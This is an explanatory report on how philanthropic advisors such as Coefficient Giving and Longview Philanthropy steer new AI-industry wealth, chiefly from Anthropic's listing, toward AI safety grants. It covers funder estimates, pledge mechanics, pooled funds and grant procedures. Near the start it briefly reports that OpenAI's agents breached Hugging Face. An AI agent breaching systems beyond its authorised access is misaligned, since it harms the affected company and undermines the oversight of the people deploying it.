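# How philanthropic advisors pass established AI safety priorities on to new donors

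## Who funds AI safety, and where new donors come from

AI safety is research, policy and field-building meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. AI companies do some of this work themselves. Nonprofits, universities and independent researchers who depend on grants do much of the rest, and most of the grant money comes from a handful of very rich people.

The grants fund technical research, policy work and field-building, which means bringing more people into AI safety. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave, runs on a $36 million grant. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators, as Stan recounts in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supports efforts to restrict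 AI through liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches. BlueDot Impact trains newcomers and in 2026 also began making quick grants to individuals and new projects.

### Who pays now

The table gives estimates for the larger funders as of August 2026. It counts only their AI safety grants and the staff who work on them.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
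|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and advisor, with money mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $400M | $1B | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advisor to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn's money | $35M | $30M | 8 |
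| Schmidt Sciences | Science funder of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $20M | 2 |

The smaller funds include Manifund (about $6 million a year), BlueDot Impact ($4 million expected in 2026), the Long-Term Future Fund (about $3 million) and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has raised about $30 million over three years.

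All of these numbers are rough. Coefficient's figure for 2025 is the sum of the grants it lists publicly in two of its funds, 226 of them at an average of nearly $1.8 million, so it omits any unpublished grants. Longview's figure for 2026 is an extrapolation. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the year. Some money is also counted twice, because Coefficient funds BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, but the overlap is too small to change the order of the list. A larger problem is that the rows measure different things, since most of Coefficient's total is one couple's money and most of Longview's comes from the donors it advises.

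Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. Tuna and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up Good Ventures, their foundation, in 2011. Since 2014 Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion to causes that include global health, animal welfare and AI safety, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). It may spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, about as much as it reportedly gave to all its causes in 2025. Good Ventures, acting on Coefficient's advice, is therefore the field's main incumbent funder, and its grants had shaped AI safety before the newer donors arrived.

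Many AI safety donors, both established and new, have some connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Its followers have favoured global health, animal welfare and the reduction of catastrophic risks, and they took up AI safety years before it attracted much money from elsewhere.

### The new money

New donors are people and families who began giving large sums to AI safety in about 2024 or later. The biggest new source of them is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The day before, it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026).

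Anthropic says roughly a fifth of its shares will go to public-benefit purposes, AFP reported in *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). Those shares have several owners, who will make their decisions separately.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each holds about 240 million shares, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026), so the pledge covers some 1.34 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83. In January, when Fortune (2026) described the pledge, it was worth around $21 billion, based on Forbes's estimate of about $3.7 billion for each co-founder's wealth. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price, according to Sataua's figures in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). The company's filing describes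 the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders have yet to settle when they will give, how much, or to whom.

Employees form a much larger group of possible donors. Anthropic has about 5,300 of them, and roughly half take part in a program that matches their gifts of equity. The company donates three shares for each one an early hire gives, and one for each one a newer hire gives. An early hire who gives $10 million in stock thus sends $40 million to charity in all, while a recent hire who gives the same amount sends $20 million. The terms have reportedly let early staff pledge up to half their equity and later staff up to a quarter. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw some $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. If half the workforce takes part, the employees' own pledges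 average between $8 million and $9 million per participant, though early hires must have pledged far more than that.

The company pays its match in Class N stock, which carries no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives holders of these shares the same economic rights as holders of ordinary Class A stock, and Class N shares generally convert into Class A when sold to an outsider.

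Anthropic itself controls a further 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, through the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company it wholly owns. The shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Unlike a nonprofit foundation, the fund is not legally required to spend a minimum share of its assets each year or make its tax returns public, although AFP notes that Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities. AI safety groups outside Anthropic may receive little of this money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effects on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, and lists safety research among the work that stays inside the company.

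OpenAI's wealth, by contrast, has so far entered philanthropy through the OpenAI Foundation, whose own staff choose the grants. The foundation holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI also plans to go public, which could create another set of individual donors.

Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, and Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has spoken of about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Those figures cover every cause. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors, and the US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder will soon give to a government-backed savings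 programme for children. If a tenth of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, it would still be more than twice what all the funders in the table expect to spend in 2026.

### Pledged, deposited and granted

Reports of this wealth tend not to distinguish between pledges, deposits and grants. A pledge is a promise that the donor can usually withdraw. A deposit is a completed gift to a charitable vehicle, most often a donor-advised fund, which gives the donor a tax deduction when the money goes in and lets them choose the recipients later. The donor cannot take the money back, but no rule sets a deadline for paying it out. An organisation can spend the money on salaries only once it receives a grant.

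A pledge can be much larger than the first grants made from it. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of 2027, using a donor-advised fund that the San Francisco Foundation hosts. The gift is unrelated to AI safety. The first grants totalled $500,000, or one per cent of the pledge, and went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes.

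Most of the individual wealth is still at the first stage. After a company lists, a lock-up temporarily bars existing holders from selling. For most Anthropic holders it lasts up to 180 days from 18 November, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner once the company reports its first-quarter results. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until that spring. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, with part of their stock eligible for release after around 180. Until then the totals will rise and fall with the market. TechCrunch valued the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match at $156 billion in total when the stock was near $95. Canelakes estimated that the same shares were worth $144 billion two trading days later.

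So the months before the spring of 2027 are when many new donors will decide how to give, and whose advice to take.

### What a philanthropic advisor does

A philanthropic advisor is an organisation that finds, checks and recommends grants for donors, who make the final decision. Its grantmakers look for promising organisations, read their plans and budgets, speak to people who know the work, and then make the case to the donor for a grant of a certain size.

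A foundation owns the money it gives away. It has a board, legal duties and usually its own staff, and it continues to exist whether or not its founder takes an interest in a particular grant. That is a lot for someone with a full-time job at an AI company to set up. A donor-advised fund is much simpler. Anthropic has arrangements with providers such as Daffy, and an employee can move shares into an account there without hiring anyone. The account only holds the money and sends it where the donor directs. An advisor takes on the separate job of working out which of several hundred research groups, policy institutes and training programmes deserves $2 million. A donor can easily combine the two by keeping shares in a donor-advised fund, asking an advisor for recommendations, and then instructing the fund to pay.

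The advice usually comes in one of two forms. With a custom portfolio, the advisor recommends a list of grants to one donor, who accepts or declines each. With a pooled fund, several donors contribute money and the fund's managers choose the grants. Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, moves most of its money through recommendations to individual donors but also runs pooled funds, including one for frontier AI.

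An advisor with a dozen or more specialists appeals to a busy donor because it has already done much of the work of finding organisations to fund. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard. AI safety is a difficult field to enter alone because many of its organisations are young and judging a research agenda takes technical knowledge. Even a donor who has that knowledge from working at an AI company may know little about policy groups in Washington or how a nonprofit manages its accounts. An outsider also can't simply look through a list of applicants, because Coefficient, the largest funder, finds most of its grants through its own staff's research.

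A new donor in this field is most likely to meet three advisors: Coefficient, which now advises other donors as well as Good Ventures; Longview; and Founders Pledge, which works with entrepreneurs. Introducing donors from Anthropic to these advisors may take little effort. Olson observes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that the company's founders and some of its staff have close ties to effective altruism. In 2010 Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, wrote a guest post about his own donations for the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient partly grew.

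New donors could make the field less dependent on a single source of money. Berger said in July 2026 that there was plenty of room for other organisations and approaches, and that he did not expect Coefficient to dominate overwhelmingly. But if many new donors rely on a few advisors who know the same organisations, they may not bring more independent judgments about where money should go. The next million dollars may well do the most good at an established grantee that an incumbent has already funded. It may also go to a group that would have found the money anyway, while a less familiar idea goes unfunded. Do donors who take this advice end up funding what was already funded, and does it matter if they do?

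## How Coefficient Giving advises donors and pools their money

Coefficient Giving spent most of its first decade advising one couple. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) dates the start of the work to 2010, when Tuna left journalism to give away most of the fortune she shares with Moskovitz. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford University's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), she recalls that most people told them to follow their passions, which didn't help them much. They had no fixed ideas about where to give and wanted research that compared causes. The couple started a separate project with GiveWell to do this research instead of hiring people at Good Ventures, which still has no staff of its own. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent in 2017, according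 to Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving*.

Keeping the researchers outside the foundation left them free to work for other donors later. In *Update on Partnerships with External Donors*, Karnofsky (2018) wrote that Open Philanthropy was not a family foundation and did not exist to serve any one person's goals. In the long run, he wanted it to help Tuna and Moskovitz give away the vast majority of their wealth, make recommendations to other philanthropists, and perhaps work as closely with some of them as it did with the couple.

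In 2018, though, Open Philanthropy had little to offer other donors. It recommended less in grants each year than Tuna and Moskovitz eventually wanted to give, so the couple could fund nearly everything it found. Karnofsky expected to seek other donors once the recommendations outgrew the couple's money. Those donors would mainly pay for grants that Open Philanthropy had already found but could not cover itself.

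Criminal justice reform reached that point early. Chloe Cockburn, who led the programme, saw far more groups worth funding than her budget allowed, so she looked for other donors. By May 2018, donors had given more than a quarter as much on her advice as she managed for Open Philanthropy. For Lewis Bollard, who ran the farm animal welfare programme, the figure was about a tenth. To make it easier for outside donors to follow Cockburn's advice, Open Philanthropy backed the creation of the Accountable Justice Action Fund, a pool of outside money that she would oversee.

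Cockburn's donors chose a cause and trusted her to find the groups to fund. They were more interested in her recommendations than in the organisation's method. One set of donors visited the office periodically for a year and followed the work as a whole, then decided to concentrate on criminal justice, where they could see the effects of their giving more directly. Others wanted to give Cockburn money to allocate. Open Philanthropy let them choose the terms. It did not put her recommendations to these donors through its full grantmaking process or list the resulting grants on its website.

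### Twelve donors and one team

Open Philanthropy launched its first collaborative fund, the Lead Exposure Action Fund, in September 2024. Lead harms children's brains even at low levels, and Coefficient attributes around a million deaths a year to it. Until recently, philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem.

A donor, Lucinda Southworth, suggested a pooled fund. Open Philanthropy already had a programme on lead exposure, which it had started in October 2023, building on grants that GiveWell had recommended. Its existing grantees included the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which had worked with Malawi's standards agency to get lead out of paint. The donors therefore joined a programme that already had a strategy and staff.

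Partners had committed $104 million to the Lead Exposure Action Fund by its launch, and the total later passed $125 million, from twelve partners. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund* names seven: the Alpha Epsilon Fund, the Gates Foundation, the ELMA Foundation, the Livelihood Impact Fund, the 10x Better Foundation, Southworth and Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *Lead Exposure Action Fund* lists its share as $20 million over four years, less than a fifth of the launch total. Most of the money was therefore new to Open Philanthropy, whose existing funder was Good Ventures.

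The donors left the choice of grants to Open Philanthropy's staff. Open Philanthropy's *LEAF* confirms that it manages the fund, and the launch announcement lists five of its staff as the team, with no board or committee of donors. James Snowden had overseen GiveWell's early work on lead before he moved to Open Philanthropy. Santosh Harish led Open Philanthropy's work on air quality in South Asia, and Tom Hird concentrated on the fund's grants. Donors mainly decided, at the start, whether to join and how much to give. The staff then found and investigated groups and allocated the money, with a plan to commit all of it by the end of 2027.

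Anna McKelvey, who makes grants through the Alpha Epsilon Fund, told the Associated Press that she and her husband give mainly through collaboratives because it spares them from competing for staff and repeating work that others have done. The lead fund had committed more than $20 million by the day it launched, and Coefficient Giving's *Lead Exposure Action Fund* lists more than 20 grants worth over $60 million since then. In the fund's first year, its grants more than tripled the world's annual philanthropic spending on lead mitigation.

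Lead exposure suited this arrangement unusually well. So few philanthropists worked on it that one team's judgment could hardly crowd out anyone else's, and staff can check progress by measuring the lead in people's blood or in the paint on sale. AI safety already had a dominant funder when the new donors arrived, and it has no equivalent way to measure progress.

### What changed in November 2025

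Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then Tuna and Moskovitz were approaching the pace of giving they needed to spend down their fortune, so the condition Karnofsky had set in 2018 was nearly met. Many people still thought the organisation and Good Ventures were the same, and the leadership wanted a name that would make it clear to other donors that they could join in.

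Coefficient Giving also turned every programme into a fund. The programmes had been internal divisions that spent mostly Good Ventures' money. The funds do the same work but can take contributions from anyone giving at a large enough scale. Each fund now has its own page, which names the contributing donors who agree to it and features selected grants, whereas Open Philanthropy kept a single central database. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the move to funds as the one substantive change beyond the name and the website. The team that works with outside donors also grew from two people to ten during the year.

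The mission stayed the same, and the partnership with Good Ventures continued, with both sides planning to expand it. The grantmakers who had run the programmes carried on under the new name, although Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of the longest-serving staff on AI strategy, left in 2025.

Coefficient also kept its method for choosing causes, which weighs three things:

- importance, meaning how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply
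- neglectedness, meaning how little philanthropic money it already attracts
- tractability, meaning how much further progress that money could bring.

In the essay announcing its relaunch, Coefficient Giving (2025) called the choice of cause the most important decision a philanthropist makes. A donor who joins a fund chooses from causes Coefficient has already selected. Berger presents this as the attraction. He told the Associated Press that Coefficient wanted to be "a little bit more opinionated" than other philanthropic consultants about where a dollar does the most good.

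Coefficient puts most of its AI money into what it considers the biggest risks, such as an autonomous system that designs a deadly pathogen. Tuna said that bias and job losses also deserve attention, but that Coefficient could contribute more by working on the safety of increasingly capable systems. A donor whose main worry is unemployment could still ask Coefficient for advice, though it has mostly chosen to work on other problems.

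### The four services

Coefficient doesn't charge donors for its help. It invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, though Berger has said there is no firm minimum. Many people at Anthropic could give that much, since the average participating employee's pledge would cover more than thirty years of giving at that rate. Liz Givens, the director of partnerships, says the donors who come to Coefficient tend to be individuals who have large ambitions but don't want to build a foundation or a big team.

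Donors' first option is to put money into a pooled fund. They choose which funds to join, and Coefficient's staff pick the grants. The number of donors varies by fund. The lead fund has twelve. The Health Aid Transition Fund, which Coefficient Giving (2026) launched in September to help poorer countries adapt to aid cuts, has three: Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor. It will recommend at least $130 million in grants over three years.

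Donors who want to decide for themselves can ask for a custom portfolio. Coefficient's staff learn what the donor cares about and select matching grants from those they have investigated. They send the donor a list monthly, quarterly or yearly. The donor can accept or decline each grant, then either pay the grantee directly or have Coefficient handle the contract, payment and reporting. One private donor already works this way on AI safety and farm animal welfare, according to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*. The Livelihood Impact Fund has a looser arrangement, partnering on all of Coefficient's grantmaking for economic growth in poorer countries and joining selected grants in two other areas.

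Donors can turn down Coefficient's recommendations, but they are still choosing only among groups that Coefficient found and approved. Coefficient says it has formally investigated more than 5,000 grants since 2012 and assesses hundreds of opportunities a year. From these it recommends to each donor the ones where it thinks that donor's money would add most, which depends partly on what Good Ventures and others will fund anyway.

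Donors can also propose their own ideas. In *Partner With Us*, Coefficient Giving offers to investigate an area with a donor if both consider it promising. It did similar work for the Skip Foundation, which commissioned an evaluation of a way to fight dengue fever with Wolbachia bacteria. Such requests can take the staff beyond their usual list, but Coefficient has a say in which go ahead because it must also consider the area promising.

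A donor who has yet to settle on a cause might start with what Coefficient calls a learning journey, which can range from a reading list to several months of meetings. Coefficient Giving's *Learning journeys* describes a philanthropist who asked in early 2025 about moving into global health. Staff discussed the donor's interests, then wrote a syllabus on the field's main problems, its funding gaps and how funders judge progress. They held eight sessions, some with outside experts, and adjusted the later ones as they learned what the donor wanted.

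The learning journey ended with a recommended portfolio that Coefficient's own team would manage. The donor was free to refuse it, and other donors go on to fund groups directly. But the syllabus had covered Coefficient's approach to philanthropy as well as the field itself, so the donor had learned to judge the recommendations partly by the standards Coefficient used to make them. This is a reasonable way to teach a newcomer, and this donor already liked quantitative methods, but it makes sharp disagreement about priorities less likely.

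Last, Coefficient offers operational help: it helps donors set up a legal vehicle for their giving, check that a grantee is sound, administer grants, set budgets and hire staff. The donor picks the grants here and can ignore any of the advice. But Coefficient will also help design a donor's framework for evaluating grants and selecting causes, so its thinking can still reach a donor who never asks for a recommendation.

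### Why AI donors mostly give separately

Unlike the lead fund, Coefficient Giving's AI safety work typically involves advising other donors on their independent giving "rather than creating centralized pooled funds", as the organisation wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), six weeks before the relaunch. Its partnerships team was then advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety.

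The main reason is that in policy work it matters who pays. A conservative group that lobbies on AI benefits from funders known to be conservative, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European funders. Pooling all these donors' money would remove that benefit, because every grant would come from the same place. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees also want less than half of their income to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. Money from a separate donor helps with that, but a larger grant from Coefficient would not.

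Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient's staff think are outstanding. Coefficient gives the example of certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Outside donors can fund these instead. For such reasons, Coefficient believes it can usually offer outside donors AI grants that do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant in the field.

Coefficient also said it wanted more funders because they could correct its blind spots. It admitted it had been slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making grants in that area in the meantime.

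Custom portfolios suit some of these aims better than others. If a think tank needs a Republican donor, or a research group needs a second large funder, it makes little difference who found the grant, because the money still comes from someone else. But correcting a blind spot takes someone who judges grants differently. A donor who relied on Coefficient's list in the years when Coefficient underrated technical safety would probably have underrated it too. Coefficient seems aware of this. It welcomed the independent advice that Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund give donors, and it offers to put its own donors in touch with other experts and advisors.

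Donors also have less evidence for judging a recommendation in AI safety. Coefficient can estimate what a grant to reduce lead in spices will achieve and compare the result with other health grants. For causes whose final goal is hard to measure, it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking grants against each other. Coefficient gives the example of the risk of a catastrophe from bioterrorism, and most AI safety grants surely belong in the same category. A donor with technical training can read a research proposal and form a view, but few donors can tell from the outside whether the tenth group on a ranked list deserved to come above the eleventh.

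The relaunch complicated this arrangement slightly by turning every programme, including AI, into a fund that donors could join. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund is therefore open to outside money in principle, but in spring 2026 its page named only Good Ventures as a partner. Others may have contributed, since the pages list only donors who agree to be named, but other evidence is also consistent with Good Ventures being the only donor. When Coefficient announced its health aid fund in September 2026, it listed multi-donor funds for lead, economic growth and a strep A vaccine as models, but none for AI. In its call for AI governance proposals, copied on Longterm Wiki, Coefficient tells applicants that Good Ventures might fund strong proposals.

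AI donors who prefer a pooled fund have had to look outside Coefficient, which offered in October 2025 to connect donors with those run by Longview and by the Tactical Opportunities Fund. In 2026, EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds with roots in effective altruism, announced one for AI in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

So most outside donors who take Coefficient's advice on AI keep a veto over each grant, which the lead fund's donors gave up. They are also likely to see more of the field, since they consider the grants one at a time. It is unclear how often they use the veto, because Coefficient does not publish how many of its recommendations donors turn down. A busy donor with a trusted advisor may approve nearly all of them.

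### How much outside money there is

Coefficient directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger put the figure for 2025 at more than $200 million, out of a total of over $1 billion, so outside donors supplied about a fifth. Coefficient's advice began in the effective altruism community, but Tuna says that most of its funding partners do not belong to that community.

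Neither the relaunch announcements nor Berger's letter gives a figure for AI safety. The Associated Press reported that the $300 million or so from the two years went mostly to global health. If "mostly" means more than half, at most about $150 million went to everything else, including animal welfare, economic growth and AI. Coefficient's published AI safety grants came to about $400 million in 2025 alone. So through the end of that year, Coefficient almost certainly directed much less money to AI safety from outside donors than from Good Ventures.

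These totals are less precise than they look. "Directed" may include money that donors have committed to a pooled fund as well as grants the fund has paid out. If so, the lead fund, which had raised more than $80 million from outside donors by its launch, would account for most of the 2024 figure. The AI donors are especially hard to trace because they can pay grantees themselves, and Open Philanthropy has in the past left outside donors' grants off its website. If each of the 20 donors it was advising in October 2025 gave $250,000 a year, the total would be $5 million a year, but one very rich donor could make the true figure many times larger.

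The balance may shift soon. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new AI wealth. Berger rejected the idea that it was becoming "the Anthropic Foundation" and said he had basically no idea how large it would grow, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each make up their own mind.

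Coefficient has nevertheless started to spend in anticipation of new donors' giving. In December 2025 it committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and later raised that to $1 billion. It said it raised the amount mainly because it had come to expect more future giving from Good Ventures and other funders.

New donors may also affect what Coefficient is willing to recommend. Berger wrote in his letter that working with more donors would bring a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation toward increased risk aversion and caution". He wants to resist it and keep making bets that occasionally look weird. AI safety was one of those bets in 2015, when Coefficient had to persuade only one couple.

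## How Longview Philanthropy turns a donor's interest into grants

Longview has had to find its donors from the start, whereas Coefficient built its research team for one couple and opened it to other donors later. Since 2018 Longview has advised rich people on their giving, and for many of them it first had to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous. Its advice is free, and other donors cover its running costs. *Longview Philanthropy*, a profile of the organisation on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Coefficient (then still Open Philanthropy) as one of those donors.

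### Two services

Longview's main service is for people who give more than $1 million a year and may eventually give far more. It offers them lessons, introductions to experts and other philanthropists, grant recommendations, checks on grantees, help with paperwork and an assessment of the results. Longview often has to help them learn about AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons policy.

In 2025 Longview Philanthropy added a service for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and already understand the case for it. These donors get much less teaching. They have an introductory call with Simran Dhaliwal, the chief executive, or with one of the AI grantmakers, who tries to match them with grants that suit their interests, industry and the country they live in. They can then see the AI team's top recommendations or pay into a private fund. Longview also offers dinners and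 talks for groups of possible donors, including one for finance professionals in December 2024 and another for a technology company's employees two months later.

The new donors are often both rich and knowledgeable about AI, but the two services are designed as if the richest donors know the least. An Anthropic employee who can afford to give $1 million a year may need no introduction to the subject. By the start of 2026, Longview was dividing its donors by background as well as by wealth. In a job advertisement, *Account Manager, Advising*, it sought one person to support AI safety donors who are technical experts and another to support traditional philanthropists who give seven or eight figures a year to a range of causes. Longview expected many of the new major donors to work in the AI industry or own shares in AI companies.

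### Before the first grant

A new donor might have sold a software company, want to give away $5 million a year and know about AI mainly from the news. Longview starts by teaching her about the risks. Its staff can invite her to briefings and private gatherings and introduce her to experts, according to Longview Philanthropy's *About*. The fullest version of the service adds a series of expert-led lessons and residential summits. The gatherings include major philanthropists, academics, industry leaders and specialists in law and policy, so she will probably meet other donors who already fund this work. Longview has also introduced three donors to the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, and all three signed.

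Longview Philanthropy's *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an older page for philanthropists, gives some idea of how Longview has introduced the subject. Longview cited a 2022 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. On average, respondents gave a 14% chance that the effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. A few very worried respondents can raise an average, so this figure doesn't show what a typical researcher believed. Longview concluded that the world needed AI systems that reliably pursue their users' goals, and enough coordination to stop a malicious or reckless actor from determining the long-term future.

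This donor therefore forms her view of the problem during the lessons, before she sees any grants. The page is a fair account of why many people fund AI safety, but it doesn't discuss bias or treat job losses as a risk to address. Coefficient also puts most of its AI money into issues other than these two. A donor who learned about AI from either advisor would probably have the same worries.

Longview has also chosen which problems to work on before a new donor arrives. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* gives three tests for a field: solving the problem would have a huge impact, progress can come quickly, and few others are working on it. These are close to Coefficient's tests of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Longview gives future generations particular weight because they could include almost everyone who will ever live. Donors cannot direct or approve its choice of areas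 or its evaluations of grants. This protects the staff from donors' whims, but a donor who finishes the lessons more worried about unemployment than catastrophe would have to persuade Longview or look for another advisor.

An engineer who joins the $100,000 service usually already has a view on AI safety, perhaps from colleagues or years of reading. Longview influences this donor later, when it recommends which projects to fund. The engineer may be able to evaluate a technical research proposal but not know whether a lobbying group in Washington is any good.

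Longview says it never simply tells donors what it thinks they want to hear. But its account managers research a donor's interests, wealth, connections and past giving, and tailor what they write to the donor's motivations. Fundraisers routinely do this, and it needn't change the advice. However, it can make the same recommendation look like a natural fit for donors who care about different things.

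### How Longview picks a grant

While the donor is learning, Longview's grantmakers are looking for projects. In its 2025 announcement, Longview said it recommended funding for:

- projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full
- projects that benefit from a donor with a certain profile, such as one from a particular country, or can take money only from such a donor
- projects that would benefit from a wider range of donors.

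Longview said these gaps could make a new donor's money several times more valuable than money from existing donors. Coefficient's estimate for outside donors is similar, at two to five times. Longview has also said that other funders leave gaps because they lack the staff or expertise, or can't take the risk.

All three rules depend on what existing funders do, so the grantmakers can't apply them without a good idea of Coefficient's plans. The rules allow a donor either to fund an organisation that Coefficient has turned down or never considered, or to add to the budget of one that Coefficient already supports but doesn't want to fund alone. The second kind of gift can make a good organisation more secure and independent, but it doesn't bring a new idea into the field. The donor can't tell from the rules which kind Longview will recommend, so she would have to ask.

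The grantmakers start with a longlist of projects from their own research and from outside experts. For each of the most promising, they decide which questions to investigate: what the grant's biggest effects would be, how competent the key people are, how the project might fail or do harm, and what would happen if Longview did not recommend it. The last question should identify projects that another funder would pay for anyway. In a second stage, they answer these questions, settle the budget and make concrete predictions about the results.

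Longview recommends a grant if at least two members of the team consider it exceptional. In principle, two enthusiasts can get an unusual project recommended however many of their colleagues disagree. That suits an organisation that models itself partly on venture capital and hopes a few great successes will make up for the failures. But the rule relies heavily on two people's judgment, and Longview doesn't define "exceptional".

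The donor then gets a written report with the case for the grant, the evidence behind it and the best case against it. Longview explains what it is unsure about and why it recommends the grant anyway. It also gives numerical predictions, with a probability for each, and a plan for tracking progress. A donor who knows little about the field can at least check later whether the predictions came true, though outsiders can't check predictions in reports they don't see.

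Once the donor approves, Longview checks the organisation's governance, legal registration and any major planned changes. The money can come from the donor's foundation or donor-advised fund, or from one of Longview's own funds. The grantee signs a letter to confirm receipt and agrees to answer follow-up questions. In regular check-ins, staff ask whether the grant has made the world better, how it compares with their expectations and whether they would make it again. They investigate again before renewing the grant.

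Longview investigates some grants much more quickly. *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a Longview Philanthropy job advertisement from June 2026, allowed for very brief investigations and write-ups "where warranted". A bill in Congress, for example, can move too fast for a two-stage investigation. Donors therefore can't assume that every grant has been through the full process.

### Who decides in each fund

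A donor who doesn't want to approve grants one at a time can pay into a fund. Longview has run three funds that cover AI, plus one for nuclear weapons policy. The table compares the three AI funds with individual recommendations.

| Route | Who can use it | Who chooses the grants | What Longview publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual recommendations | Major donors | The donor, from Longview's recommendations | Mainly totals and areas of work |
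| Frontier AI Fund | Donors giving over $100,000 | Longview's staff | Totals; detailed reports go to donors |
| Digital Minds Fund | Donors giving over $100,000 | Longview's staff | Calls for proposals; detailed reports go to donors |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Anyone, until it closed in 2026 | Longview's staff | Annual reports on its grants |

The Frontier AI Fund opened in December 2024. By September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, it had raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of a little over $600,000 each. The recipients worked on research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy. Longview doesn't publish the fund's first report but offers it to people considering a gift of more than $100,000.

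Longview Philanthropy (2025) explained in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* that sending reports only to donors lets it use the private funds for riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. An advocacy group, for instance, may not want its opponents to read about its plans. But the secrecy also means that other funders can't easily see what the 18 organisations are, and critics can't check how many of them Coefficient was already supporting.

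Longview's grantmakers also decide when to pay for a project from the private fund, when to use the public one and when to recommend a grant to an individual donor, according to Longview Philanthropy's 2025 job advertisement, *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*. So a donor who can veto every grant still sees only the projects that staff have chosen to send her. Most of the money Longview directs moves through recommendations. Even if the Frontier AI Fund had spent all of its first $20 million in 2025, that would have been less than a third of what Longview directed that year.

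The Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview launched in August 2022, was much smaller and let anyone support work on extreme risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview chose projects whose value an ordinary donor could readily understand. In 2025 the fund took in $1.5 million from 2,171 people, an average of about $700 each. The fund had granted over $3.5 million when Longview announced its closure. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least a tenth of their income, processed the donations. Those it received by 30 September 2026 went into a final round of grants.

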